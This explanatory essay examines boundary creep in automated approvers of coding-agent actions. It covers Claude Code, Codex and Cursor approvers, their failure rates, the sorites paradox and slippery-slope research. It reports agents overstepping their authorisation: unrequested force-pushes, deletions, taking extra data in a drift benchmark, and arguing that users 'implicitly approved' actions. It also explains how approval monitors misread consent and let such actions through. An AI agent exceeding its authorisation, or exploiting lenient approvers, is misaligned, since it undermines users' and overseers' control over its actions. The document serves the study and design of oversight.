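# Boundary creep through chains of precedent in automated approval of agent actions

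## How agent actions are approved automatically, and how past approvals enter new decisions

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, sending data or changing files. Some of these actions can do lasting damage, so most agent products include an approver, which is the model, rule set or person that decides whether a proposed action may run. In early coding agents, the user was the approver and clicked "approve" or "deny" at a prompt. Since the spring of 2026, the makers of three coding agents have offered to let a second AI model do much of that work. One way this can go wrong is boundary creep, in which the approver allows an action because it resembles an earlier one, and the new approval then supports the next. The range of allowed actions widens although nobody decided to widen it.

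Suppose a company's written rule lets an agent copy error logs to an internal folder for debugging. On Monday, the engineer responsible for the system reads the rule and approves such a copy. On Tuesday, the agent proposes copying the log to the team's bucket, which is shared cloud storage. The rule does not mention buckets, but the automated approver allows the copy because the same log is going to another internal location. A week later, the agent proposes copying the log to the bucket of a contractor who has joined the work. The approver compares this with Tuesday's request, finds the same file, command and bug, and approves again. A log that may contain customer names and access tokens has now left the company. The engineer would very likely have refused if the agent had asked on Monday to send the log to an outside firm.

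Tuesday's decision served as a precedent, an earlier decision that gives a reason to decide a later case the same way. Approvals form a chain of precedent when each rests on its resemblance to the one before. The permitted region is the set of all actions the approver would allow, and the boundary is its edge. In the example, the boundary moved from an internal folder to another company's storage. Monday's decision was a founding approval because an accountable person made it directly under the written rule. Nobody settled its reach, the set of later actions it licenses.

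An approver could have broken this chain by comparing factors, the recorded features of a case that count for or against approval. One such factor is whether only employees can read the destination. A new case follows a fortiori from an old one if its case for approval is at least as strong on every recorded factor. The contractor's bucket is weaker than the team's on employee-only access, so the approver could distinguish the precedent, that is, decline to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. This works only if somebody recorded the factor. The company could also have set an anchor, a fixed reference that later approvals cannot move, such as a ban on sending any logs outside the company.

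### Approval fatigue

People make poor approvers at high volume, and the companies give this as a main reason for replacing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them closely.

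Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

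The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the alternative that performed better. Low stakes might explain a poor overall score, but they explain the fall within a session less well. That fall is a problem for using old approvals as precedents. A click on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon leaves the same record as a considered decision, but it hardly counts as a founding approval, because the person who clicked may not have applied any rule.

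### Three approvers in use

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, 2026, the same day as Willison's note *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order of checks, beginning with the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. Most read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, chiefly shell commands and network operations, goes to a classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default (Sonnet 4.6 at launch).

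The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the prose because an agent can argue for its own actions, for instance by writing that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

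Anthropic tested the launch version of the approver on its employees' work. Among 10,000 real tool calls, the approver blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. Anthropic separately collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. The approver let through about nine of these (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

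More than half of those misses were actions that the classifier's first stage had flagged and its second stage then allowed. At launch, the first stage was a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, and the second reasoned more slowly about whatever the filter had flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. With Auto-review, released in April 2026, a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits: a shell command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, or a visit to a new website. Auto-review is optional, and the user is the reviewer by default. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible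 updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. After a denial, the main agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports published results, including an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after three. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened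 security and irreversible operations. These figures are for the launch version, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a newer version.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shipped its own Auto-review on May 29, 2026, as the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox when possible, and the rest go to a classifier on a small model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The classifier uses the user's current request and custom instructions, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*. It can also open files in the workspace, because judging a command such as "python script.py" requires knowing what the script does. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and may try something else. If the agent still judges that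 the action makes sense, Cursor prompts the user.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. They don't report how often the classifier lets dangerous actions through.

The products can't be fairly ranked on these numbers because the numbers measure different things. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of benign actions, while Cursor's 4% is a share of all reviewed actions, both good and bad. Anthropic's 17% is based on real overreach, while the 9.7% that OpenAI's reviewer missed is based on invented cases. None of the figures measures whether the boundary moved from one month to the next.

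### How an earlier approval reaches a later decision

Each of the three approvers applies a written policy to the proposed action and to what the user asked for, and none relies mainly on precedent. Earlier approvals still enter their decisions by some of the following routes.

| Route | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered command rule | Yes; broad rules lapse while the mode is on | Yes | Yes, as an allowlist |
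| Session transcript | Yes, without the agent's prose or tool results | Yes, with the agent's visible updates and tool outputs | Current request and custom instructions; no reported use of earlier approvals |
| Case store | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Policy text drafted from past sessions | Yes, with /auto-mode-setup | Only if the user has Codex analyse old sessions | None reported |
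| Labels from past cases | For testing | For testing | For testing |

A remembered command rule is the bluntest of these. The user approves a command and, in the same click or later in a settings file, tells the product to stop asking about commands like it. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators can also write rules that match the opening words of a command. A good rule of this kind is narrow, like one of OpenAI's examples, which allows the two commands that view and list code changes on GitHub. Every later command that fits the pattern runs without a new judgment, so the pattern alone determines what the approval covers.

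Users often write very broad approval rules. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw a "sizable minority" do the same in OpenAI's internal traffic. Claude Code suspends these broad rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that even these can let through a destructive argument that the user did not foresee, such as a script path. A setting closes that gap by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

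The session transcript influences decisions less mechanically. If the user wrote "yes, upload it to the team bucket" an hour ago, the classifier sees both that message and the earlier upload command when it judges the next upload. Neither is a rule, so the model has to work out how much each one permits. Codex's reviewer receives the main agent's visible updates, which can include a claim that the user already agreed to this sort of thing. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the agent's messages. When Anthropic tried including them along with tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases.

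When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript shows the agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be. A step that the agent chose itself then looks like one that the user requested. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the agent delegates it, while the difference is still visible.

Transcripts can also lose a user's instructions. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes, the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it re-reads the instruction from the transcript at every check, and in long sessions, compaction condenses older messages to save space. Anthropic warns that the boundary is lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

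The most direct way to bring in precedent would be a case store, a database of past requests and decisions that the approver searches for the most similar cases before it decides. A request involving the contractor's bucket would retrieve the earlier approval involving the team's bucket, which would count in favour of the new request. None of the three companies reports using a case store, but it is an obvious thing to build for an organisation that already logs thousands of decisions and wants its approver to be consistent.

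Policy text drafted from past sessions is harder to recognise as precedent. Claude Code's classifier treats every bucket and internal domain as external until the user lists it as trusted, so in the opening example it would stop even the copy to the team's bucket. The command /auto-mode-setup drafts this list. It reads the project's files and settings, and it takes the names of hosts, buckets and programs from commands that Claude ran in recent sessions. It never reads the user's messages. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit single entries afterwards. If a user has no such list, Claude Code offers to run the command after blocking several actions.

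A person approves the new text, so the boundary doesn't widen by default, but the draft can omit conditions the user attached to an earlier approval. Suppose a user once let the agent copy a single log to the contractor's bucket and wrote "just this once". The materials for the draft include the bucket's name but not those words. If the name appears in a list of twenty and the user accepts the list, one exception becomes a standing permission to send data there, and the next session's classifier will treat it as policy. Anthropic reports no such case; the possibility follows from what the command reads. Codex has a looser equivalent, since it keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's machine and OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse them before changing the policy.

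The last way past approvals can enter new decisions is through labels, the approve-or-deny decisions recorded for past cases. Developers can train an approver on these labels or use them to test whether its decisions are correct. All three companies report testing on cases from internal use, and none reports training its approver on past approvals. Testing alone can still carry users' approval habits into the approver. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's acceptance rate against requests that users had approved. If those users approved requests without checking them, a reviewer that stops a bad action they allowed will look too strict, and a developer who tunes it for fewer interruptions will make it more lenient.

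Labels can also become outdated. The right answer for the same kind of action may change when a company moves its data or rewrites its policy. This is an instance of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a case's features and its correct label. Gomes and McPeak started with about twelve hours of developers' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled rows, and had to relabel or regenerate test data when they changed the policy. A developer uses a fixed test set to check whether the approver's decisions have changed, by repeatedly running the approver on the same cases, which have settled answers and are never used for learning.

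### When one approval passes for a pattern

The best field evidence that approvers overextend earlier approvals comes from the overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push (a command that overwrites shared code history), a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". In another case a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push that the user never mentioned.

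This is the step from Monday's folder to Tuesday's bucket, seen in a deployed product. The approver had the facts about the action right but applied an earlier approval too broadly, so better detection of dangerous commands would not have helped. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Ignoring earlier consent also has drawbacks. When Anthropic showed the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

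The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent than the launch classifier met. The user must now identify what is at risk as well as permit the action. To approve a force-push, for example, the user must say which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says that it is a standing approval. Anthropic describes this as the intended behaviour but gives no new count of cases in which consent was misread.

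The finding supports only the first link in a chain of precedent. The sample contained about nine misses, and Anthropic does not say how many involved an earlier approval rather than a vague request. It also does not describe a case in which a mistaken approval was used to justify another, so these cases cannot show whether chains form in practice.

### Overreach within a single task

Boundary creep is a change in what an approver would allow next time. It is easy to confuse with an agent exceeding its authority on its own. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email may search a manager's mailbox because the extra detail would improve the draft. The agent has exceeded its authority, but the boundary has not moved, because the search is still out of bounds afterwards. Boundary creep can happen even if the agent never exceeds an instruction, for example when a user keeps asking for slightly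 more.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents overstep their authorisation. It defines an authorisation boundary by the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may go on acting. An agent drifts if it takes at least one action outside that boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, with no attacker prompting it. The paper's Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks. Each can be completed through permitted steps, but details in the results of those steps also reveal several tempting shortcuts. For example, a result may hint that more useful information is nearby, and the agent can either ignore the hint or fetch the information.

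Across 13 models, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs. Weaker models drifted less, partly because they did less. The model with the lowest drift rate, 3%, finished only 27% of its tasks. Drifting was seldom necessary, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model completed the task without drifting in at least one run. For the three models that drifted most, a task that produced drift once did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs. Taking more data than the task needed was the most common form of drift, and it tended to occur in the first half of a run.

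Cao and colleagues call the benchmark an "opportunity-conditioned stress test, not an estimate of drift prevalence". They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts, so some model had already strayed on every task, and the rates in ordinary use could be far lower. A human auditor checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so the drift in the rest may not have been avoidable.

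Even much lower rates would matter to an approver that handles thousands of requests a day. When a capable agent finds an out-of-bounds step useful, its request can be plausible and close to something the user did authorise. Agents will keep making such requests without intending to push the boundary outwards. The benchmark cannot show how such requests affect later approvals, because it covers one user and one session at a time, so an approval in one task cannot become a precedent in the next.

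## Why a series of small extensions can add up to a large one

Each step in the log example was small, but together the steps moved the log outside the company. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since antiquity. They usually credit the original puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and call it the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap.

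### The sorites paradox

With sand, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap.
3. Therefore, a million grains of sand are not a heap.

The same argument works for an agent that wants to copy an error log:

1. The agent may copy the log to a folder that one employee can read.
2. If the agent may copy the log to a place that some number of people can read, it may also copy it to a place that one more person can read.
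3. Therefore, the agent may copy the log to a place that a million people can read.

In each case the first premise is plainly true and the conclusion plainly false. If A(n) means "a place with n readers is acceptable", the first premise is A(1) and the second is that A(n) implies A(n + 1) for every n. Together they yield A(1,000,000) after 999,999 steps. The logic is so simple that most philosophers blame the second premise. It expresses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), following the philosopher Crispin Wright, calls tolerance, the idea that a small enough difference between two cases never changes the verdict.

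Tolerance, the premise that one small change never makes the difference between acceptable and unacceptable, is hard to give up because each instance of it sounds reasonable. An engineer who allowed 40 readers and refused 41 would struggle to say what the extra person changed. But the premise also works in reverse. If a million readers are too many, and removing one never makes an unacceptable copy acceptable, then even one reader is too many. An approver that reasoned this way from a clear denial would end up blocking harmless work.

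Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, describes the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true in classical logic: the first case in the series is acceptable, the last is not, and no acceptable case is next to an unacceptable one. If the verdict never changes between neighbouring cases, the last case must get the same verdict as the first. Holliday studies weaker logics in which all three claims can hold, but these logics give up a familiar principle, such as the principle that either a statement or its negation is true.

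An approver can't leave its boundary vague, because each action either runs or doesn't. Suppose it judges the million possible copies in order, from one reader upwards. Unless it approves all of them, there is a first one that it denies, and that is where its boundary lies, even if nobody chose it. Sending doubtful cases to a person adds a third answer, but this creates two boundaries, one between "approve" and "ask" and another between "ask" and "deny".

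### Why "similar enough" does not carry along a chain

"Older than" is a transitive relation, which means that if one server is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, the first is older than the third. "Similar enough" is not transitive. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, uses a numerical scale to show what happens when a decision-maker treats it as if it were.

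Rizzo and Whitman place cases on a scale from 0, the clearest case against taking some action, to 1, the clearest case for it. Two cases count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court takes the action in a case at 0.95, follows that precedent at 0.90, then at 0.85, and so on down to 0.1. Each case is only 0.05 from the one before, but the last is 0.85 from the first and belongs with the clear cases against. Rizzo and Whitman call this process "sorites with precedent".

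A chain can also go wrong because the meaning of "similar" changes from one link to the next. For example, an orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both have the same shape, but this doesn't imply that an orange is like a cigar.

The log chain has this second fault. On Tuesday, the approver compared destinations and found that both were internal. A week later, it compared the file, the command and the bug, which were identical. Both comparisons were accurate, but Tuesday's approval depended on the destination being internal, and the contractor's bucket was not. An approver that records only "similar to an approved case", and not how the cases were similar, cannot detect that the basis for comparison has changed.

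### What the replies to the paradox mean for an approver

Philosophers disagree about why tolerance fails, and their explanations point to different ways of handling borderline requests.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, and vagueness is only our ignorance of that number. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, argues that the boundary depends on how people use the word overall, in a way that nobody can trace. Under his margin-for-error principle, someone can know that a case is acceptable only if slightly worse cases are acceptable too. An approver that approved only what it could know to be acceptable would therefore stop short of the true line and deny the last few acceptable actions, because it could be right about those only by luck.

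Many philosophers find hidden boundaries implausible, and the view has an awkward consequence for precedent. If use fixes the boundary of "acceptable", and an approver's own decisions count as use, then a long enough chain of approvals could shift the boundary and make the later approvals correct.

Supervaluationists say that a vague word can be made precise in several admissible ways. A statement is true if it holds under all of them, false if it fails under all of them, and otherwise neither. "There is a largest acceptable number of readers" is true because every precise version of the rule has such a number. But no single number is the largest under every version, which is why nobody can point to the faulty step. An approver could apply the same idea by approving what every reasonable reading of the written rule allows, denying what every reading forbids, and asking a person about the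 rest. An approver that can only answer yes or no needs a default for the middle group, and only denial stops a chain there.

The weakness is that "reasonable reading" is also vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. A slightly looser reading of the rule resembles one the approver already accepts, so creep can start again at the edge of the grey zone.

Degree theories let statements be partly true. Suppose acceptability falls evenly from 1 to 0 over ten steps. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, a standard choice for such theories, an "if–then" statement falls short of full truth only by as much as its second half is less true than its first. The statement "if this case is acceptable, so is the next" is therefore true to degree 0.9 at every step. Each step looks fine, but the small losses add up, and the conclusion is true to degree 0. This suggests that an approver should carry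 the loss forward, so that an approval five links from the founding approval lends less support than the founding one. The approver must still turn the final number into a yes or a no, and that requires a sharp cut-off, which is incompatible with tolerance.

Degree theorists also have to explain what determines the numbers. Cases often differ in several ways. For example, two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being clearly redder. Similarly, a log with one access token and fifty readers doesn't clearly rank above or below a log with five tokens and ten readers.

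Contextualists trace the paradox to the act of comparing cases. Diana Raffman argues that people confuse tolerance with a weaker claim that is true, namely that two neighbouring cases deserve the same verdict when someone considers them together. That claim doesn't imply the paradox's conclusion, which is about the last case considered alone. Raffman adds that a speaker who has to classify every case in turn switches verdicts at some point, and then becomes inclined to reclassify the few cases just before the switch. In Delia Graff Fara's related explanation, people avoid distinctions that take effort, and the effort is greatest when two very similar options are both in view.

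If the contextualists are right, the choice of comparison affects the approver's decision. An approver that sees the request for the contractor's bucket beside last week's approval sees two nearly identical requests, but if it sees the same request beside Monday's copy to an internal folder, the switch to a different company is hard to miss. Raffman's account also suggests that when an approver denies a request in a chain, someone should review the few approvals just before it.

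In later work, Raffman holds that a vague word has several permissible stopping places, all arbitrary. On this view, an organisation can stop at 40 readers without proving that 41 is worse, as long as 40 is within the permissible range. If it wants the line to hold, it also needs to protect it from case-by-case argument.

### Whether one approval makes the next more likely

The paradox proves that no approver can consistently accept tolerance while clearly approving some actions and clearly refusing others. The further claim that a real approver will gradually approve more is causal, and it needs evidence about how decisions affect one another. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) separates the logical and causal versions of the slippery slope argument. It treats only the logical version as a distinct kind of argument, because the causal version is an ordinary warning about bad consequences.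 Those consequences are why the problem matters to someone who runs an approver.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) says that a decision starts a slippery slope if it materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision that the first decision-maker opposes. This can happen even when the later decision does not follow logically from the first and there is a good distinction between the two, because later decision-makers may not draw that distinction.

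One of his mechanisms is small change tolerance, the habit of giving smaller changes less scrutiny. Judges have limited time. A judge who finds liability in four closely related situations may quickly conclude that it covers everything between them, and examine closely only a precedent that differs greatly from the rest. Commentators, too, have little reason to write about a slight mistake. A legal rule can therefore move from A to B to C to D although nobody would have gone from A to D directly. Judges may not notice the movement, because they are used to presenting each decision as something the rule already covered. An approver designed to save computation by approving requests that closely match earlier approvals, and carefully reviewing only unusual ones, would have the same habit.

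Wanting to treat a new case the same as an earlier one can also cause a slide, even if nobody changes their mind. In *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an excerpt on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines nine judges choosing among three rules on insulting epithets: the state may punish none of them, only bigoted ones, or all of them. Four judges want the state to be able to punish all of them. Three want it to be able to punish only bigoted ones, and their second choice is none. The last two want it to punish none, but think that singling out bigoted epithets is the worst option.

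A direct vote on the broad exception, which would allow punishment of all epithets, fails five to four. The narrow exception passes seven to two. Once it is law, the two judges who find it unprincipled would rather extend it than keep it, so the broad exception passes six to three. The three who voted only for the narrow exception helped bring about the result they like least. Five judges would still rather have no exception than the broad one, but they can remove it only if none of them feels bound by precedent.

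A committee that writes an approver's policy could follow the same path from "no contractors" through "one trusted contractor" to "all contractors". A single model has no voting blocs, but an equality argument can still influence it if its instructions tell it to decide like cases alike. A user makes such an argument by asking why one contractor got the log and another didn't.

Volokh's third route from one precedent to the next is a change in attitudes caused by the earlier decision. Judges often assume that past decisions were sound, partly because experienced people wrote them with care, so a precedent can change a later judge's view of what is right. Writing a limit into the decision may not help, as Volokh points out in *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, another excerpt on the blog. Later judges may find the permission persuasive and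 the limit arbitrary, and keep only the permission. An approver could likewise keep a user's permission but drop the "just this once" attached to it, even when those words are still in the transcript.

An approval can reasonably count as evidence that an action is safe if somebody examined the action. Along a chain of approvals, this reasoning counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the engineer judged Monday's copy and each of nine later approvals relied on the one before, the record contains ten approvals but only one independent judgment, which was about an internal folder.

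### Evidence that a nearby approval moves a judgment

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested a single link of this kind on psychology students. They invented a dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection as places of outstanding natural beauty. A place qualified if it had an "unusually high" number of large animal species, a deliberately vague criterion. Participants learned that places with 259 and 224 species had qualified, while places with 149 and 114 had not. They also learned of one more qualifying place, which had 218 species for half of the participants and 194 for the other half.

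Everyone in this part of the experiment then judged a new place with 179 species. When the extra approved place had 194 species, 11 of 15 participants said the new one qualified. When it had 218, none of 15 did. The result fits a simple rule of following the nearest decided case. The nearest refusal was 30 species away in both cases, while the nearest approval was 15 away in the first and 39 away in the second.

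Two further groups read a warning that protecting the extra place would lead to protecting the place with 179 species. They rated the warning 4 out of 10 on average when the extra place had 194 species, and 2.6 when it had 218. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three more experiments that support the same explanation. The more similar the two ends of a slope were, the more likely people were to put both in one category, and the stronger they found the warning.

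This is good evidence that one approval can lead to the approval of a borderline case. But the groups were small, the answers had no consequences, and the participants had little information besides the precedents. The 2006 experiment also stopped after one judgment, so it did not test whether a new approval at 179 would have led to the approval of a place with 165.

### When slopes slide and when they hold

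Critics of slippery slope arguments ask why people who can recognise a bad decision today would be unable to refuse it tomorrow. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because these critics think the argument treats future decision-makers as machines. Rizzo and Whitman answer partly that different people usually decide at different times, and none of them controls where the series leads. Earlier decisions also make later ones easier. A judge who makes an exception out of sympathy risks looking like a renegade, but the risk shrinks with every similar exception already made. An ordinary judge will therefore make a tenth exception when only an unusually soft-hearted one would have made the first.

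The objection applies in an unusual way to automated approvers, because they are machines. They have no reputation to protect and can apply the same written rule to the thousandth request as to the first. But they may also start each review with no memory of earlier ones, and see only the latest precedents rather than the decision that began the chain.

Rizzo and Whitman also identify conditions that make a slide more likely, and vagueness is central among them. A rule may use a vague word, such as "sensitive", or it may be clearly worded but hard to apply because the decision-maker lacks the facts, which they call empirical vagueness. For example, "Never send customer names outside the company" is clear, but an approver that can't open a log doesn't know whether the rule forbids sending it. In both situations precedent becomes the easiest guide, and following precedent where terms are vague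 is, in their words, "a recipe for the occurrence of sorites-style slopes". Disagreement about a rule's purpose also makes a slide more likely. If one reviewer thinks the rule protects customers and another thinks it protects trade secrets, each sees resemblances that the other would reject, and a chain of precedents can use both.

Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, applies the slippery slope argument to itself. Such arguments assume that we are bad at keeping to distinctions. If we are, we will also be bad at telling sound slippery slope arguments from unsound ones, and accepting a few will lead us to accept too many. For example, an approver that denied every request that might start a chain would deny almost every request, since almost any approval might start one.

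An earlier step can make the next one harder. Schraub (2012), in *Sticky Slopes*, describes social movements whose victories blocked their further goals, for instance because they caused a backlash or the public grew tired of the issue. Similarly, a company might tighten its approver's policy after an approved action caused an outage.

How often slippery slopes are resisted is an open question. Volokh says that his analysis "cries out for empirical research", but that such research is hard because a later decision might have happened without the earlier one. More than twenty years later, *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) still finds only a few lines of empirical work on the psychology of slippery slope thinking. Any claim that most slopes are resisted, or that most are not, is therefore an impression.

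The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different decision-makers. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely if everyone is fully informed, has unlimited time and has single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it. An approver comes close to this if it judges each request against a clear written rule and can see all the relevant facts, so the critics are right about that kind of approver. Volokh, like Rizzo and Whitman, is right about an approver that fills the gaps in a vague rule with the nearest earlier approval.

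### How fast the boundary can move

In a simple model of the bad case, every action has a risk score from 0 to 1. A person makes a founding approval at 0.10, and harm begins at 0.60. The automated approver allows any action within 0.05 of one already approved, and each new approval becomes a precedent. The frontier is the highest approved score.

If every request goes as far as the rule permits, the frontier moves from 0.10 to 0.15, then to 0.20, and so on. The harmful region is 0.50 from the starting point, so the tenth request reaches it. Each request, including the tenth, differs from its precedent by only 0.05.

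Nobody has to push this hard for the frontier to arrive. Suppose that requests fall evenly at random between 0 and 1. Only those in the strip just above the frontier, 0.05 wide, can move it. One request in twenty lands there, and those that do move the frontier by 0.025 on average, half the width of the strip. The average advance per request is

0.05 × 0.025 = 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125.

Covering 0.50 at that rate takes 0.50 / 0.00125 = 400 requests. The exact average is about 413, because the last step usually overshoots the line. The number varies by chance, and about two runs in three would take between 300 and 500 requests. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 requests reached the reviewer, so 400 reviewed requests would come from about 5,600 actions.

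Halving the permitted step makes the frontier take four times as long to cover the same distance, because it halves both the chance that a request lands in the strip and the distance gained when one does.

| Largest permitted step | Requests needed if each is as bold as possible | Average advance per random request | Random requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.00125 | about 400 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 0.0003125 | about 1,600 |
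| 0.01 | 50 | 0.00005 | about 10,000 |

Even with the strictest similarity test in the table, the chain of approvals ends in harmful actions. A stricter test delays this, but the delay may be short for an approver that handles thousands of requests a day.

Occasional resistance also only delays the crossing. Suppose the approver refuses nine out of ten requests in the strip and keeps no record of the refusals. The frontier then moves at a tenth of the speed but still crosses after about 4,000 requests, even though an observer could accurately report that the approver resists most attempts to extend a precedent.

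Under these rules, only a gap of more than 0.05 between request scores stops the frontier for good. If the frontier is at 0.30, any request scoring between 0.30 and 0.35 will move it. But if agents never propose anything between 0.30 and 0.36, the next possible request is at least 0.06 away, so the approver denies it and the frontier stays at 0.30.

Real requests are more clustered than random ones, so there may be wide gaps between them, and these gaps may be all that stops some boundaries from creeping. But an unplanned gap gives little security, because a new tool or contractor can bring requests that fill it. A pause is also easy to mistake for a gap. If requests were random, the chance that 100 in a row would miss the strip is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so a long quiet spell is good evidence of a gap in what agents request now, but not of a gap in what they will request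 next month.

Recording denials as well as approvals changes the outcome. Suppose a person firmly denies a case at 0.60, and the approver gives each new request the same answer as the nearest decided case. At first, requests below 0.35 are closer to the approval at 0.10, and those above it are closer to the denial. Each new decision then narrows the undecided range from one side or the other. With random requests, the boundary settles between 0.10 and 0.60, at 0.35 on average. It stays out of the harmful region, but exactly where it stops depends on the chance order of requests. This may be part of why the boundary moves less readily in courts, which also record their refusals, than in the simple model.

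This creep can happen only if the approver accepts requests riskier than those it has already approved. If it accepted only requests that follow a fortiori from earlier approvals, nothing riskier than 0.10 could pass and the frontier would never move.

### The same effect in cluster analysis

The same behaviour occurs in single-linkage clustering, a statistical method for sorting items into groups. It defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members, so an item can join a group by being near any one member, however far it is from the rest. The method is notorious for chaining, which means producing long groups whose ends have little in common. The approver in the model does single-linkage clustering with a cut-off of 0.05, starting from one founding approval.

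Complete-linkage clustering uses the distance between the farthest members instead. With the same cut-off, a new action could join only if it lay within 0.05 of *every* approved action. If the first approved action were at 0.10, the approver would still allow small variations, but nothing above 0.15, however many requests arrived.

Complete linkage has its own drawbacks. It makes the result depend on which harmless case arrives first. If the approver allowed an action at 0.06, the ceiling would drop to 0.11, because every approved action must be close to the new member too. Approving a *safer* action would thus rule out actions that were permissible the day before. The approver would also have to allow an action at 0.15 and deny one at 0.151, with no justification except that the line has to fall somewhere.

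## Choosing how far one approval reaches

Both clustering rules use distance to determine which actions an approval covers. An approver's designer can also set that reach in other ways, from a single run of one command to every command that resembles it. Narrow settings interrupt people more often, and wide ones let more actions run without a new judgment.

| Reach of one approval | Cost in interruptions | What it lets through |
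|---|---|---|
| The exact action, once | A question every time, even for repeats | Only what the person saw |
| The exact action, always | A question for every variation | The same command after its effect has changed |
| A command pattern | No questions about matching commands | Every matching command, whatever its arguments do |
| Any case at least as strong (a fortiori) | A question whenever a case is weaker on any recorded factor | Cases whose dangers nobody recorded |
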